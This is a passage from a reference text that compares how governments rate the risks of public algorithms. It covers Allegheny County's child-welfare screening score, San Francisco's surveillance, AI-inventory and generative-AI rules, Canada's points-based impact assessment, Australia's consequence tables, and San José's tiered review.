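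In August 2016, the county's Department of Human Services began giving screeners a score for these reports. Screeners could already look up a family's history in county records, but they had little time to do it and no consistent way to weigh what they found. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which weighs the records for them. University researchers led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein developed the tool for the county.

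The tool draws on a data warehouse that links the records of several public services. The first version used records of child-welfare history, jail, juvenile probation, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and welfare benefits. These records covered the child, parents and other people named in the report.

A statistical model uses these records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The first version estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county closed the case, and the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The county later kept only the foster care prediction. The score does not include what the caller said, so the screener has to weigh that separately.

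The score is mostly advisory. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override that. The investigators who then visit the family do not see the score. The score affects the children and adults in thousands of reports a year, and they can't opt out.

The ratings below are this reference's own, on a scale of low, medium and high. They do not come from the county or the toolkit.

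The **impact** is high. If the county wrongly investigates a family, an investigator may question the children, inspect the home and talk to teachers or doctors, and the case can end with a child in foster care. If the county wrongly closes a report, a child may stay in danger. Either error could justify the rating even if it affected only a few dozen families, so the exact number hardly matters.

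**Data use is high risk** because people in drug treatment gave their information to get well, and the county uses it to estimate whether they will lose a child. Some might avoid treatment if they knew. A team that looked only at past child-welfare reports, which are a natural source for this purpose, might choose medium. The model also predicts whether the department and a court will place a child in foster care, while the county wants to know whether the child is in danger.

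**Accountability risk is medium.** A person makes the decision, and the county has published the method, a pre-launch ethical review, and outside evaluations, all of which lower the risk. But the highest scores lead to an investigation by default unless a supervisor stops it. Families do not learn their scores, so a parent can't point out that the model relied on, for example, a jail record belonging to someone else with the same name. A team that gave most weight to the parent's position could reasonably rate this risk high.

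**The risk of historic bias is high** because Black children in the county are reported at a higher rate than white children. Each report leaves a record, even if it was unjustified, and a longer record can raise the score the next time someone calls. Income has a similar effect, since parents who use a public clinic for depression appear in the data but those who pay a private therapist do not.

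The risk of **technical bias** is medium. The linked records are broad, and the county has many past cases to learn from. But a family that moved in last month may have almost no local history and so get a low score. The training data also lacks investigation results for cases the county closed without investigating, so the county has to guess what it would have found.

The table matches these ratings with measures. Of these measures, engagement, monitoring and a review board are in the toolkit, and the others follow from the reasons for each rating.

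| Risk category | Rating | Main reason | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | High | Both kinds of error can seriously harm a child or family | Review board with power to stop the project; community engagement before launch |
| Data use | High | Treatment and benefit records serve a new purpose | Board approval for each data source; removal of sources that add little accuracy |
| Accountability | Medium | Staff decide, but families can't see or challenge a score | Written reasons for overrides and for following the default; a way for families to correct records |
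| Historic bias | High | Past reports and use of public services affect the score | Comparison of scores and outcomes by race and income; checks against outcomes outside the department's control |
| Technical bias | Medium | Thin records for some families; unknown outcomes in closed cases | Performance monitoring; a warning to the screener when a family has little data |

Some of these mitigations are harder to carry out than they look. In community engagement, for example, the people with the most relevant experience are parents the department has investigated, and they have good reason not to criticize it in front of its staff. The county could put them on more equal terms by paying an outside group to run the meetings, keeping names out of the notes, and stating beforehand which parts of the design are still open. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* found that toolkits often present outside groups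 as sources of information with no ability to shape the system. Parents, too, can do little more than comment if the department has already approved the data sources.

A team can test the trade-off in the data-use measure by building the model with and without the drug treatment records and comparing the results. Suppose the full model gives high scores to 70 of every 100 children who later enter foster care, and the reduced model to 69. The county would then be using thousands of people's treatment histories to identify one more of every 100 such children. Knowing this, some board members would still think the records worth using.

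Monitoring needs care because the model predicts foster care placement, which depends partly on the department's own decisions. Suppose 20 percent of black children and 20 percent of white children with a score of 15 enter foster care within two years. If investigators are quicker to remove black children from similar homes, the two groups differ in actual danger even though the score looks equally accurate for both. The tool's developers have compared scores with hospital records because treatment for injuries depends less on the department's decisions. That check works better for physical abuse than for neglect, which often leaves no injury to treat.

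Even with three high ratings, going ahead with the tool is defensible as long as screeners remain free to disagree with the score and actually do so, which researchers have examined by studying their overrides. The best argument for going ahead is that screeners already had access to many of the same records and used them unevenly, so dropping the tool would not have kept a family's history out of the decision. However, a score gives that history more weight and applies any bias in it to every call, which is the best argument against using one. The case for going ahead would be much weaker in a county that could not provide the board, the checks by race and a way to correct records.

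### How one changed fact alters the result

Suppose the county used the score alone to decide, investigating every report above a cut-off and closing every report below it. The accountability rating would rise from medium to high, because nobody would make a decision that a family could question. The other ratings would stay the same, because the data and the model would not change.

Using the score as advice and applying it automatically are one step apart on the scale, but they can lead to quite different decisions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports score above the cut-off. With the score as advice, staff might investigate 150 of those 200, plus 250 of the other 800 because something the caller described alarmed them, for a total of 400. Under the automatic rule, the county would investigate all 200 reports above the cut-off and no others. Fifty families would face an investigation that staff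 would have thought unnecessary, and the county would close 250 reports that staff would have looked into.

The score leaves out what the caller said, so that information would not affect decisions under the automatic rule, even though a budget office might welcome halving the number of investigations. Monitoring would reveal some of the resulting harm, but only after it happened. An appeals process would help the 50 families at most, because a child in one of the 250 closed cases is unlikely to file an appeal. Only giving the decision back to a person would address the problem, and if the county refused to do that, the right recommendation would be not to proceed.

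Accountability risk would also be high if a vendor owned the model and would not show the county how it worked, but the mitigation would differ. The county could demand access in the contract or have researchers build an open model from the county's own data. It would have reason to abandon the project only if both failed.

A change of purpose affects other ratings. If the county used the same scores only to offer families free childcare or home visits, which they could decline, the impact rating would fall to low or medium, since a wrong flag would mean an unwanted phone call. A full review board would then be hard to justify. The data use rating would probably stay high, because parents might object just as strongly to a stranger calling with an offer based on their treatment records.

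The two kinds of bias would also have different effects depending on what a high score leads to. If it leads to an investigation, families with long public records bear most of the harm. If it leads to help, families with hardly any records, such as recent arrivals, lose out, and the county would need to find them some other way.

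## Who used the toolkit, and what rules does San Francisco apply now?

The toolkit's best-documented trial was at its debut, the Data for Good Exchange in September 2018. Local governments tried it on their own algorithms, including child-abuse screening and New York's teacher evaluations. Nobody seems to have published the ratings they reached. A conference session can show whether people understand the questions, but it is too short for all of Part 1. The trial also did not test Part 2, because nobody there could set up a review board or renegotiate a contract.

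The main account of later use comes from McKinney, a co-author of the toolkit. In February 2019, McKinney wrote that a large mid-Atlantic city, unnamed for privacy reasons, had held an internal meeting about the toolkit and planned to use it on two projects, one on housing and one on public health. Two other US cities had told the team that they had "forked" the toolkit, or copied it to adapt, and were using it to structure data science projects. These reports are believable, but they are limited evidence because McKinney had an interest in the toolkit's success, the mid-Atlantic city had only made plans, and the account includes no ratings, mitigations or results from any of the three cities.

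The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the toolkit but gives no use cases for it. This is only weak evidence that nobody used it, because the catalog relies on users to submit examples, and cities can download the free toolkit without telling anyone.

No public record seems to show that San Francisco scored any of its own systems with the toolkit. An analyst may have filled in a worksheet without publishing it, but a citywide program is unlikely. In 2024 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, found that the Department of Technology did not generally know which AI products other departments were using. The city's first guidelines on generative AI, from December 2023, list the guidance their drafters reviewed, which came from Boston, San José, the United Kingdom, the White House and California's governor. The toolkit is not on the list. One possible reason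 is that Bonaguro, the only one of the five authors who worked for San Francisco's government, had left before the release.

McKinney wrote that the team had many ideas for improving the beta version, that a project lead from the group Data for Democracy would join them, and that GovEx would add the toolkit to its training courses in 2019. No revised edition appears to have followed.

San Francisco did write other rules for its technology, mainly an approval process for surveillance technology, a public inventory of AI, and guidelines for staff who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Only the guidelines sort uses by level of risk.

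### Surveillance technology: approval without levels

In June 2019, nine months after the toolkit's release, surveillance rules became law as Chapter 19B of the city's Administrative Code. They cover devices and software intended mainly to collect or process information that someone could link to a person or group. A department that wants such a technology must assess its impact and propose a policy for using it. The Board of Supervisors adopts the policy only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the policy will protect civil liberties.

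*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), a report by auditors at the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that the city uses the same approval process for surveillance technology whatever the risk. A device that anonymously counts people entering a park needs the same approval as a drone capable of face recognition. The Committee on Information Technology (COIT), which guides the city's technology policy, had one full-time employee to administer the process.

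By August 2024 the city had approved 53 policies, but 31 technologies that departments were already using when the law passed still had none. The police department owned 22 of those 31, including GPS trackers. The San Francisco Administrative Code lets a department keep using such a technology until the Board acts on a policy for it, so delay has little consequence for the department.

Some of the riskiest uses are exempt from the process, because the exemptions depend largely on who owns the technology. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves by certifying that compliance would obstruct their investigations or prosecutions, partly because state law limits what a city can require of them. The auditors counted 26 exempt technologies at the district attorney's office and 22 at the sheriff's. GPS tracking is exempt if the sheriff does it but not if the juvenile probation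 department does. In March 2024, voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new technology for a year before they propose a policy, and then keep using it until the Board decides.

The auditors recommended matching oversight to risk, as San José does. The Board rejected this for two reasons that are hard to reconcile. It said that COIT had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice, and that the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk, for the sake of equity and consistency.

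A better argument for a uniform rule is that it doesn't depend on anyone's rating, so a department can't avoid a public vote on a drone by calling it low risk. But with one employee and dozens of technologies, work on park counters takes time away from the police department's backlog, and the exemptions have already made the rule far from uniform.

The audit also showed that required reports can contain little useful information. Departments had to report each year on whether a technology worked and how much it intruded on privacy. In its report on drones, the fire department said only that it had used them "according to policy." The police department's report on its gunshot detectors gave the number of alerts but no analysis of how many were real gunshots. The city has since reduced the requirement to one report per department every two years.

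In 2026 the Board also considered a proposal to have the Controller audit surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The proposal was part of a 362-page ordinance to clean up the city's codes. According to Mission Local (2026), the city attorney's staff had worked with a Stanford lab, using AI to find redundancies in the code. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were crucial to civil liberties. Myrna Melgar, who also voted no, agreed with the substance of the changes but thought there were too many for one bill. Board President Rafael Mandelman, the sponsor, argued that staff were writing reports that often went unread, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

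The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a 7–4 vote for the ordinance on July 14. That was its first reading, and an ordinance needs a second vote before it goes to the mayor. Later Public Press coverage treats the change as already made.

The new schedule lets problems go unnoticed for longer, though it does not let departments acquire anything they could not acquire before. Even under the annual rule, the audit published in October 2025 examined departmental reports from 2022 and 2023. With five years between audits and the same delay, a department that began ignoring its policy just after one audit could continue for most of a decade before the next audit's findings came out. Residents can still complain and sue, but they have to know about a violation first.

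### The AI inventory: disclosure without levels

The inventory began when Supervisor Hillary Ronen asked which AI programs the city used and learned that no one person or department knew, according to Government Technology's *San Francisco Bill Would Require City Catalog AI Uses*. The Board passed Ronen's ordinance without opposition in December 2024.

The result is Chapter 22J of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024). A department head must answer 22 questions about each AI technology. The first 16 are mostly about the product, such as what data trained it, how it works, how accurate it is, when its accuracy falls, and whether anyone has tested it for bias. In the ordinance, the city anticipates that vendors will supply those answers. The last six are about how the city will use the technology, including who will interact with it, how its output could affect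 people's rights or access to services, whether it could replace workers, and what the city will do about its risks.

Someone with honest answers to all 22 questions could rate most of the toolkit's categories. The questions cover impact, whether the vendor can reuse the city's data, human oversight, and the conditions that make the product less accurate. The main gap is historic bias. A department must report the results of any bias tests, but no question covers how past policy or discrimination shaped the data.

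However, nobody has to rate anything on a scale. The question about risks and mitigations requires only a description, and no answer triggers a required safeguard or approval. Two examples in the ordinance require the same 22 answers, even though their mistakes could have very different consequences. The city's 311 app uses AI to suggest a type of service request from a resident's description or photo, and a mistake might send a pothole complaint to the wrong crew. The public health department uses an AI tool that gives doctors supporting information when they confirm a stroke, and a mistake there could contribute to brain damage or death.

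The original bill may have been more ambitious than the enacted version. Government Technology's *S.F. Bill Calls for Inventory of AI Tools City Uses* described it as requiring an assessment of whether the city's AI could displace workers, make biased decisions, create security risks or intrude on privacy. Under the enacted version, departments describe these risks themselves. Ronen acknowledged the plan's limits, saying, "We're not prohibiting any uses."

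The exemptions partly serve as a bottom tier. A department does not have to list AI that it uses solely for internal administration, such as transcription, spell-checking or sorting email, provided the technology doesn't affect rights, staffing decisions or services. Internal cybersecurity tools are also exempt unless they involve surveillance of the public or otherwise affect people's rights or safety. These exemptions are sensible, but a department has to judge whether a tool qualifies. An analyst could describe a program that ranks buildings for inspection as "data analysis and visualization", one of the exempt examples, even though the ranking determines which tenants get an inspector.

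The inventory leaves out some algorithms because the ordinance covers only systems that "infer" from their input how to generate an output. A points formula that an official calculates by hand is an algorithm under the toolkit but probably not AI under Chapter 22J, even though it can affect someone's life as much as an AI system can.

The city had six months from the ordinance's effective date to begin publishing answers and a year to complete the inventory, so the final deadline fell in early 2026. The catalog record for the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* (2025) dates from July 2025 and lists January 15, 2026 as the date of first publication. In February 2026, the record still described the inventory as preliminary and possibly incomplete. The published table has a row for each technology a department reported and a column for each question.

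The same record commits the city to an update every two years, which does not fit the ordinance well. The law requires the city to list a technology it is in the process of buying before acquiring or using it. On a two-year schedule, a tool bought in March 2026 might not appear until 2028, too late for residents to object before the purchase.

Enforcement mainly targets missing entries. Anyone can notify the city's chief information officer that a department has left out a technology, and the department then has 30 days to correct the omission. If it does not, the Board must hold a hearing at which the department head explains how the department will comply. The Controller also reviews the responses each year and reports whether each department has complied. The fire department's drone report is a reason to hope that this review checks the quality of the answers as well as whether they were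 given.

### The generative AI guidelines: three levels

San Francisco's first generative AI guidelines had no risk levels. They were a list of dos and don'ts, which AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces as *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines*. Staff had to check everything and disclose every use, even if ChatGPT had only helped to revise an email.

The City and County of San Francisco's latest *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines*, dated July 7, 2025, group uses by risk and set safeguards and disclosure rules for each group. This grouping is the part of the city's current rules closest to the method it helped write in 2018, but the staff member doing the task chooses the risk level without a worksheet or separate scores.

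**Low-risk uses** are internal tasks such as drafting memos, summarizing meetings and writing code. Staff should summarize only material they already know and generate code only in programming languages they understand, so that they can catch mistakes. They no longer have to disclose these uses.

**Medium- to high-risk uses** affect the public or involve sensitive work. They include translating public documents, drafting interview questions for job applicants, and supporting decisions about services, enforcement or eligibility. Staff must have deep expertise in the subject, watch for bias and record the use through the Chapter 22J process. The AI must never make the final decision. People affected by the work must get a plain-language notice that names the tool and gives a contact for questions, corrections or appeals.

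Prohibited uses include creating deepfakes, inventing survey respondents, making official decisions without expert human review, and relying on AI to review legal or regulatory issues. Whether some of these bans apply depends on what a person does with the output. Melgar told colleagues that she had relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to understand the 362-page code bill. An aide could probably use a chatbot to find the important sections and then read them, but briefing a supervisor from the chatbot's summary alone might break the rules.

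Not requiring disclosure for internal drafts is proportionate, since few residents need to know that a chatbot shortened a memo. The middle level is less well designed because it covers too much. It applies the same safeguards to a flyer for a street fair and to advice on whether a family qualifies for housing aid. Those safeguards are likely to be stricter than the flyer needs but not strict enough for the housing advice.

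Translation shows how hard it is to separate low-risk uses from higher-risk ones. The low-risk list includes "improving language access" between the public and city staff, while the higher-risk list includes translating public-facing content. An employee who uses AI to talk with a Cantonese speaker at a counter could therefore treat the task as low risk, even if they are discussing a deadline for keeping benefits. A mistranslated date in that conversation could do more harm than one in a flyer, because a colleague has time to check the flyer.

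### Why a rating must attach to a use

The city has made Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose AI assistant, available to all its staff, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Responsible Use of AI in City Government*. Most of the algorithms that cities brought to the toolkit in 2018 had a single job, so rating the product was nearly the same as rating its use. Copilot Chat has no single level of impact, because it can draft both a party invitation and a letter cutting off someone's benefits.

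Suppose a department's staff use the assistant 10,000 times a month, 9,800 times for internal emails and summaries and 200 times for letters telling residents that their benefits will stop. If 2 percent of the results in each group contain an error that nobody catches, the department will have 196 flawed emails and summaries, most of which waste a few minutes, and 4 flawed letters, any of which could leave someone without money for rent.

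Rating the product by its typical use would make it low risk and leave the letters with no special protection. Rating it by its riskiest use would require the strict safeguards for every use. If the safeguards add 10 minutes per use, staff would spend about 1,630 extra hours a month on routine emails and summaries to protect 200 letters. Applying the safeguards only to the letters would take about 33 hours.

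The city can check once per product whether the vendor can train its models on city data, how long it keeps conversations, and how secure its systems are, because these don't change with each request. The guidelines allow staff to enter more sensitive data into Copilot Chat than into ChatGPT Enterprise for this kind of reason. Approval on these grounds means only that a caseworker can safely enter a client's file. It isn't evidence that the assistant can judge whether the client qualifies for help.

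San Francisco's surveillance law already makes a similar distinction. It prohibits departments from using face recognition but lets them buy devices that include it. The AI inventory fits general-purpose tools less well, because it has one row for each technology that a department reports. A single row for Copilot Chat would have to describe the purpose, affected people and risks of everything the department's staff do with it. The exemption for internal administration is also hard to apply to such tools, because it covers only technology used "solely" for that purpose. One caseworker who consults Copilot Chat about eligibility could end the exemption for the whole department without anyone noticing.

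Rating by use has its own drawback, because it makes every employee an assessor. A caseworker might ask for a summary of a familiar file, which is low risk, then ask which facts matter most, and finally ask whether the family qualifies. By the last question, the use has moved up a risk level, but the software doesn't flag the change, and the caseworker may not think of it as a new task.

Checking afterward is also difficult. The city keeps Copilot Chat conversations for 30 days, so a resident who appeals a decision after six weeks may find no record of what the caseworker asked or what the assistant answered. Keeping the higher-risk conversations longer would help, but the city would first have to identify them.

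## How do other governments turn answers into tiers and duties?

Staff who use San Francisco's toolkit choose their own mitigations after rating an algorithm, and the city's AI inventory collects answers without attaching any duties to them. Some other governments have written rules for turning answers into risk levels or duties. In Canada's federal government, answers to a questionnaire earn points, and the total sets a level with fixed duties. Australian federal agencies compare a possible harm with written descriptions and pick the level that fits. In San José, California, staff first sort proposals by risk and send only the riskier ones to a full review.

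The same algorithm can receive quite different treatment under these designs. Much depends on how an assessor handles a question nobody can answer, and on whether a safeguard can lower the rating.

### Canada: adding up points

Canadian federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before deploying an automated decision system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the rule covers systems that support a decision as well as those that make one, so a department can't avoid the assessment by having an official give final approval.

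The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide, dated May 2026, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. They fall into eight areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
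| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions as of spring 2025. Under "algorithm", a department states whether the method is a trade secret and whether it is hard to explain. Under "impact", it rates how reversible a decision's effects are, how long they could last, and how badly the decision could affect people's rights, health and finances. A separate question covers harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, the two kinds of error a tool like Allegheny County's can make. Under "data", the department states whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination, and it may answer "unsure".

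Most of this would be familiar to someone who had used the toolkit. The assessor still has to decide whether an effect on someone's rights is "moderate" or "high", and the software then turns the answers into a level.

The points are value judgments. Kaye (2025), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that the Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. Using personal data, for example, adds points. Officials have adjusted the scoring as they added questions. Kaye concludes that finding out whether the scoring works as intended would require a more robust assessment.

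The impact and decision areas together can contribute at most 60 of the 169 points, or 35.5 percent. Oddly, a system with the worst possible answers in both areas and no points elsewhere would reach only the second of four levels, about 27 points short of the third. Few real systems would score this way, since a decision that can drastically change someone's life usually draws on personal data, which adds points. But a simple formula that uses little data could come close.

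Missing knowledge can also lower the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate risk on the risk questions. Read literally, the instruction means that a department that doesn't know whether its errors are reversible should choose "reversible". Some of the data questions avoid this problem by including an "unsure" option, but most of the impact questions don't have one.

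### The 15 percent deduction

If a department earns at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent from its raw impact score; otherwise, the raw score stands. The result is the "current score", and its percentage of the maximum determines the level.

Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so a department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction and one with 62 gets the full deduction. Consultations are worth only 10 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still qualify by earning 62 of the other 67.

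Suppose two systems have raw scores of 60 and 58 percent, and both qualify for the deduction. (These are percentages of the maximum. A raw score of 60 *points* would be only 35.5 percent.) The calculation is:

- 60 × 0.85 = 51 percent, which is still Level III
- 58 × 0.85 = 49.3 percent, which is Level II

Without the deduction, both systems would be at Level III. The deduction turns a raw score of 59 percent into 50.15. The published range for Level II ends at 50 and Level III starts at 51, so the software presumably rounds.

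The deduction has its widest effect at the top of the scale. Level IV starts at 76 percent, and the 15 percent deduction lowers a raw score of 88 percent to 74.8 percent. Any system with a raw score from 76 to 88 percent, about half the Level IV range, can therefore drop to Level III.

### What each Canadian level requires

The duties come from Appendix C of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The table lists the main ones from the 2023 text, which the government has since amended.

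| Level | Current score | Peer review | Who may decide | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | One expert | The system alone | Documentation | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | One expert | A person makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Two experts | A person makes the final decision | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

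A deputy head is the top civil servant in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. Under the 2023 text, a department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. At Level II and above, the department also had to notify the public that it was using automation and analyze how the system would affect people who differ in gender, age and other characteristics.

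The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirements for a human decision and senior approval at Levels III and IV. They extended public notice and basic training to Level I and removed the journal option. They also added a duty at every level to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system. In San Francisco, such a record would replace one office's estimate of how often judges depart from the pretrial formula's advice.

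Some duties apply at every level. Every department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor results, and give people whatever means of challenging a decision are available. The 2023 directive also required the government to keep the right to inspect and test a vendor's proprietary system, whatever its score. It is sensible to require this for every system, because a rating may come too late to change the contract.

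Under the 2023 text, the drop from 58 to 49.3 percent would leave the peer review the same, but a person would no longer have to make the final decision, the deputy head would no longer have to approve the system, and staff would no longer have to take a course.

### Can doing the required work lower the level?

The official guide seems to contradict the 15 percent deduction. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat writes that the measures in Appendix C are meant to reduce risk, but "their implementation does not alter the impact level assigned to a project."

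A department answers the mitigation questions as part of the assessment, and any deduction comes off before the software assigns a level. The level then determines the duties, so a department that carries out its Level III duties stays at Level III. Only a new assessment with updated information can change the level.

However, the guide calls for departments to complete the questionnaire twice, once at the start of the design phase and again after building the system but before launch, to check that the results match what they built. Some measures could count toward both the duties and the mitigation score. For example, Appendix C requires explanations for people who are denied a benefit, and one group of mitigation questions covers the reasons the system produces for its decisions.

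Suppose a department starts with a raw score of 58 percent and 55 mitigation points. It gets no deduction, so the system is at Level III and a person must make the final decision. Over the next year the department adds an audit trail, better explanations and a recourse process, partly to meet its duties, and its mitigation score rises to 62. In the second assessment, the deduction brings the current score down to 49.3 percent, so the system moves to Level II and a person no longer has to make the final decision.

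The rules allow this, and it has some merit, since good safeguards reduce risk and a deduction gives departments a reason to adopt them early. But an audit trail helps to reconstruct an error after it happens, while a person making the decision might prevent it. It would be safer to let the deduction reduce lesser duties, such as training, and to base the need for a human decision on the raw score.

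The first assessment also gives credit for plans. In the 2025 wording, a department says at the design stage whether it will consult various groups, and at the implementation stage whether it has. The second assessment therefore checks whether the department kept promises that may have lowered its first score.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officers manage a workload of benefit claims give a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30. The mitigation score was too low to reduce the raw score, but the system was still at Level I, the lowest tier, so it needed no peer review or public notice.

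Publishing the assessments is also a duty, and it has helped people outside government. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that the assessments are the main public source of information on the automated tools that affect his clients. Documents published with one assessment showed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin influenced how a tool sorted applicants to a youth work program. A lawyer can use that information in a client's case, whatever level the tool received. But Tao was surprised to find such detail, and Kaye describes its publication as rare.

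### Australia: matching harms to descriptions

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* to its guidance on assessing AI contains no points. It is a table of consequences for Australian federal agencies, with a row for each of eight risks and five levels from "insignificant" to "severe". The risks are poorer access to services, unfair discrimination, stereotyping, harm to people, businesses or the environment, loss of privacy, two kinds of security problem, and damage to public confidence in the government. Two of the rows, in condensed form, show how the descriptions work:

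| Level | Unfair discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Almost no effect; staff fix problems before they cause harm | Handling errors that compromise no sensitive data |
| Minor | Isolated cases affecting a small number of people | Limited sensitive data about a small group gets out |
| Moderate | Noticeable harm to certain people or groups | A breach of a moderate amount of sensitive data, with some distress |
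| Major | Major, tangible harm to individuals and several communities | Serious misuse of data about a large part of the population |
| Severe | Systemic, severe harm across much of the population | Possible exposure of vast numbers of people; sensitive data used in ways likely to draw criticism, with little choice for individuals |

The descriptions give an assessor more guidance than the word "moderate" alone, though assessors could still easily disagree about the meaning of phrases such as "noticeable harm". Harm to the public and damage to the agency's reputation have separate rows, so staff are less likely to rate one in place of the other.

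A consequence level covers only severity, so an assessor pairs it with a likelihood level, usually on a grid with one axis for each. A severe breach that staff think will almost never happen might then get the same rating as a moderate one they expect every year.

Likelihood is easier to judge when the harm comes from a system's normal operation. Allegheny County's use of drug treatment records fits part of the description of a severe privacy consequence, since families can't opt out. It is also certain to happen because the tool works that way, so it would rank highest for both severity and likelihood on any risk grid. The likelihood of a data leak from the same tool would have to be estimated.

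The Digital Transformation Agency's *Basic information*, the first part of the guidance, calls the results "inherent" risk ratings. In risk management, that term normally means the risk before safeguards, but many of the consequence descriptions already include a response. Discrimination is rated "insignificant" if staff find and fix it before it causes harm, and "minor" if "corrective measures" limit its effect. An agency could therefore choose a lower level because it trusts its monitoring, and the rating would then already include a safeguard. A cleaner approach is to rate what would happen if nobody noticed the problem for a few months, and to consider the monitoring afterward.

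Australia's policy also uses the word "insignificant" to help define which systems it covers. It applies to any use of AI whose failure or misuse could cause "more than insignificant harm", and to AI that materially influences administrative decisions, uses personal data, or deals directly with the public without human review. It does not cover incidental uses such as grammar checkers. Systems in areas such as recruitment, policing, health and education call for extra care but are not automatically high risk.

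One officer completes the assessment and another with suitable authority approves it, including the ratings. Outside experts are optional. Agencies should revisit the ratings whenever the data, functions or users change. Whatever the rating, an agency that wants AI to make a decision under an Act of Parliament generally needs express authority in legislation.

### San José and the GovAI Coalition: sorting first

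Both federal methods depend on someone having time to fill out a long form. San José instead spends a little time on every proposal to decide which ones need more. The city describes a process in which all technology purchases go through a procurement review, every proposal gets an initial risk analysis, and only those of medium or high risk need an impact assessment.

San José developed its approach alongside other governments. According to the city's *Government AI Coalition*, vendors had been reluctant to answer questions about their products from its privacy team and from staff at other agencies. San José called a meeting in November 2023, which about 50 agencies attended. The group became the GovAI Coalition and published its first templates in March 2024. One is the AI FactSheet, a standard form on which a vendor states what data trained its product, how well it performs and in what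 conditions it works poorly. A vendor has more reason to answer a form that dozens of its customers use than a questionnaire from one city.

The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) is a template with blanks for an agency's name and officials. Under it, the agency's chief AI officer, or someone in a similar role, sorts systems into tiers. The two most important factors are whether the people affected can opt out and how severe the potential harm is. Severity depends on the kind of output, the level of human oversight, the area of life affected, how long the effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it.

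There is no formula for combining these. The officer compares the system with lists of typical traits and examples:

- **Low risk:** people opt in, the output is only informational, and any effects are brief and reversible. An example is software that matches people to appointment times.
- **Medium risk:** the system uses identifiable information, people can opt out, and a person makes the final decision. One example is a model that evaluates loan applications for a loan officer.
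- **High risk:** people can't opt out, and the system can seriously affect their jobs, health care, liberty or benefits, often with little oversight. Examples include face recognition and software that recommends criminal sentences.

Real systems mix these traits. The handbook's example of a hard case is a chatbot that uses ChatGPT to tell residents how to apply for social welfare programs, which could be medium or high risk depending on the context. The GovAI Coalition advises officers who are unsure to choose the higher level and do a full review, the reverse of Canada's instruction on unknown answers. The Coalition's rule is better for a first screening because an unnecessary review takes some staff time, but if the officer wrongly rates a system as low risk, nobody may look at it closely again.

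Missing information also counts as a sign of risk on these lists. A low-risk system has known accuracy figures and documents showing how it stores data safely, while unknown data storage practices are a trait of medium risk. A vendor that refuses to answer questions can therefore make its product harder to approve.

Safeguards affect the tier here too, through the traits. The loan model is medium risk because a person makes the final decision, while a system that estimates people's credit risk without human oversight is high risk. Canada's system treats a human decision mainly as a requirement for high levels, although its questionnaire also records whether automation is full or partial. Lowering the tier because of human oversight is risky if the loan officer approves whatever the model recommends. The handbook's assessment form has a more useful question, where staff choose among four degrees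 of autonomy, from a system with no human intervention to one that can't act without it.

### What a full review involves

For a medium- or high-risk system, the department requesting it completes an impact assessment form, and the vendor completes the FactSheet. The form covers the reasons for automating, the groups affected, possible misuse, how residents can appeal an error, and who has the authority to stop the system. If the risk is significant or the public is likely to be interested, the chief AI officer also arranges in-person outreach, especially to communities that have trouble commenting online.

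The officer and the agency's technology staff then approve or reject the proposal, and some proposals may go to the city council. Before launch, the agency may need a protocol for collecting, using and sharing data. It adds the system to a public inventory, publishes the two forms and trains the users. Afterward, the department may have to report each year on accuracy, effectiveness and cost. A new version of the product can trigger a new review.

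Medium- and high-risk systems both get a full review, so the boundary between low and medium matters most. An officer who can't decide whether the welfare chatbot is medium or high risk will examine it either way, and the choice mainly affects how much public outreach it gets and how senior the approver must be.

Under the handbook, some systems need a review regardless of their traits. These include predictive policing, license plate readers, automation of decisions that normally need human review, and anything expensive enough to require a formal request for proposals. San Francisco's pretrial formula was free, so it would not have met the cost threshold.

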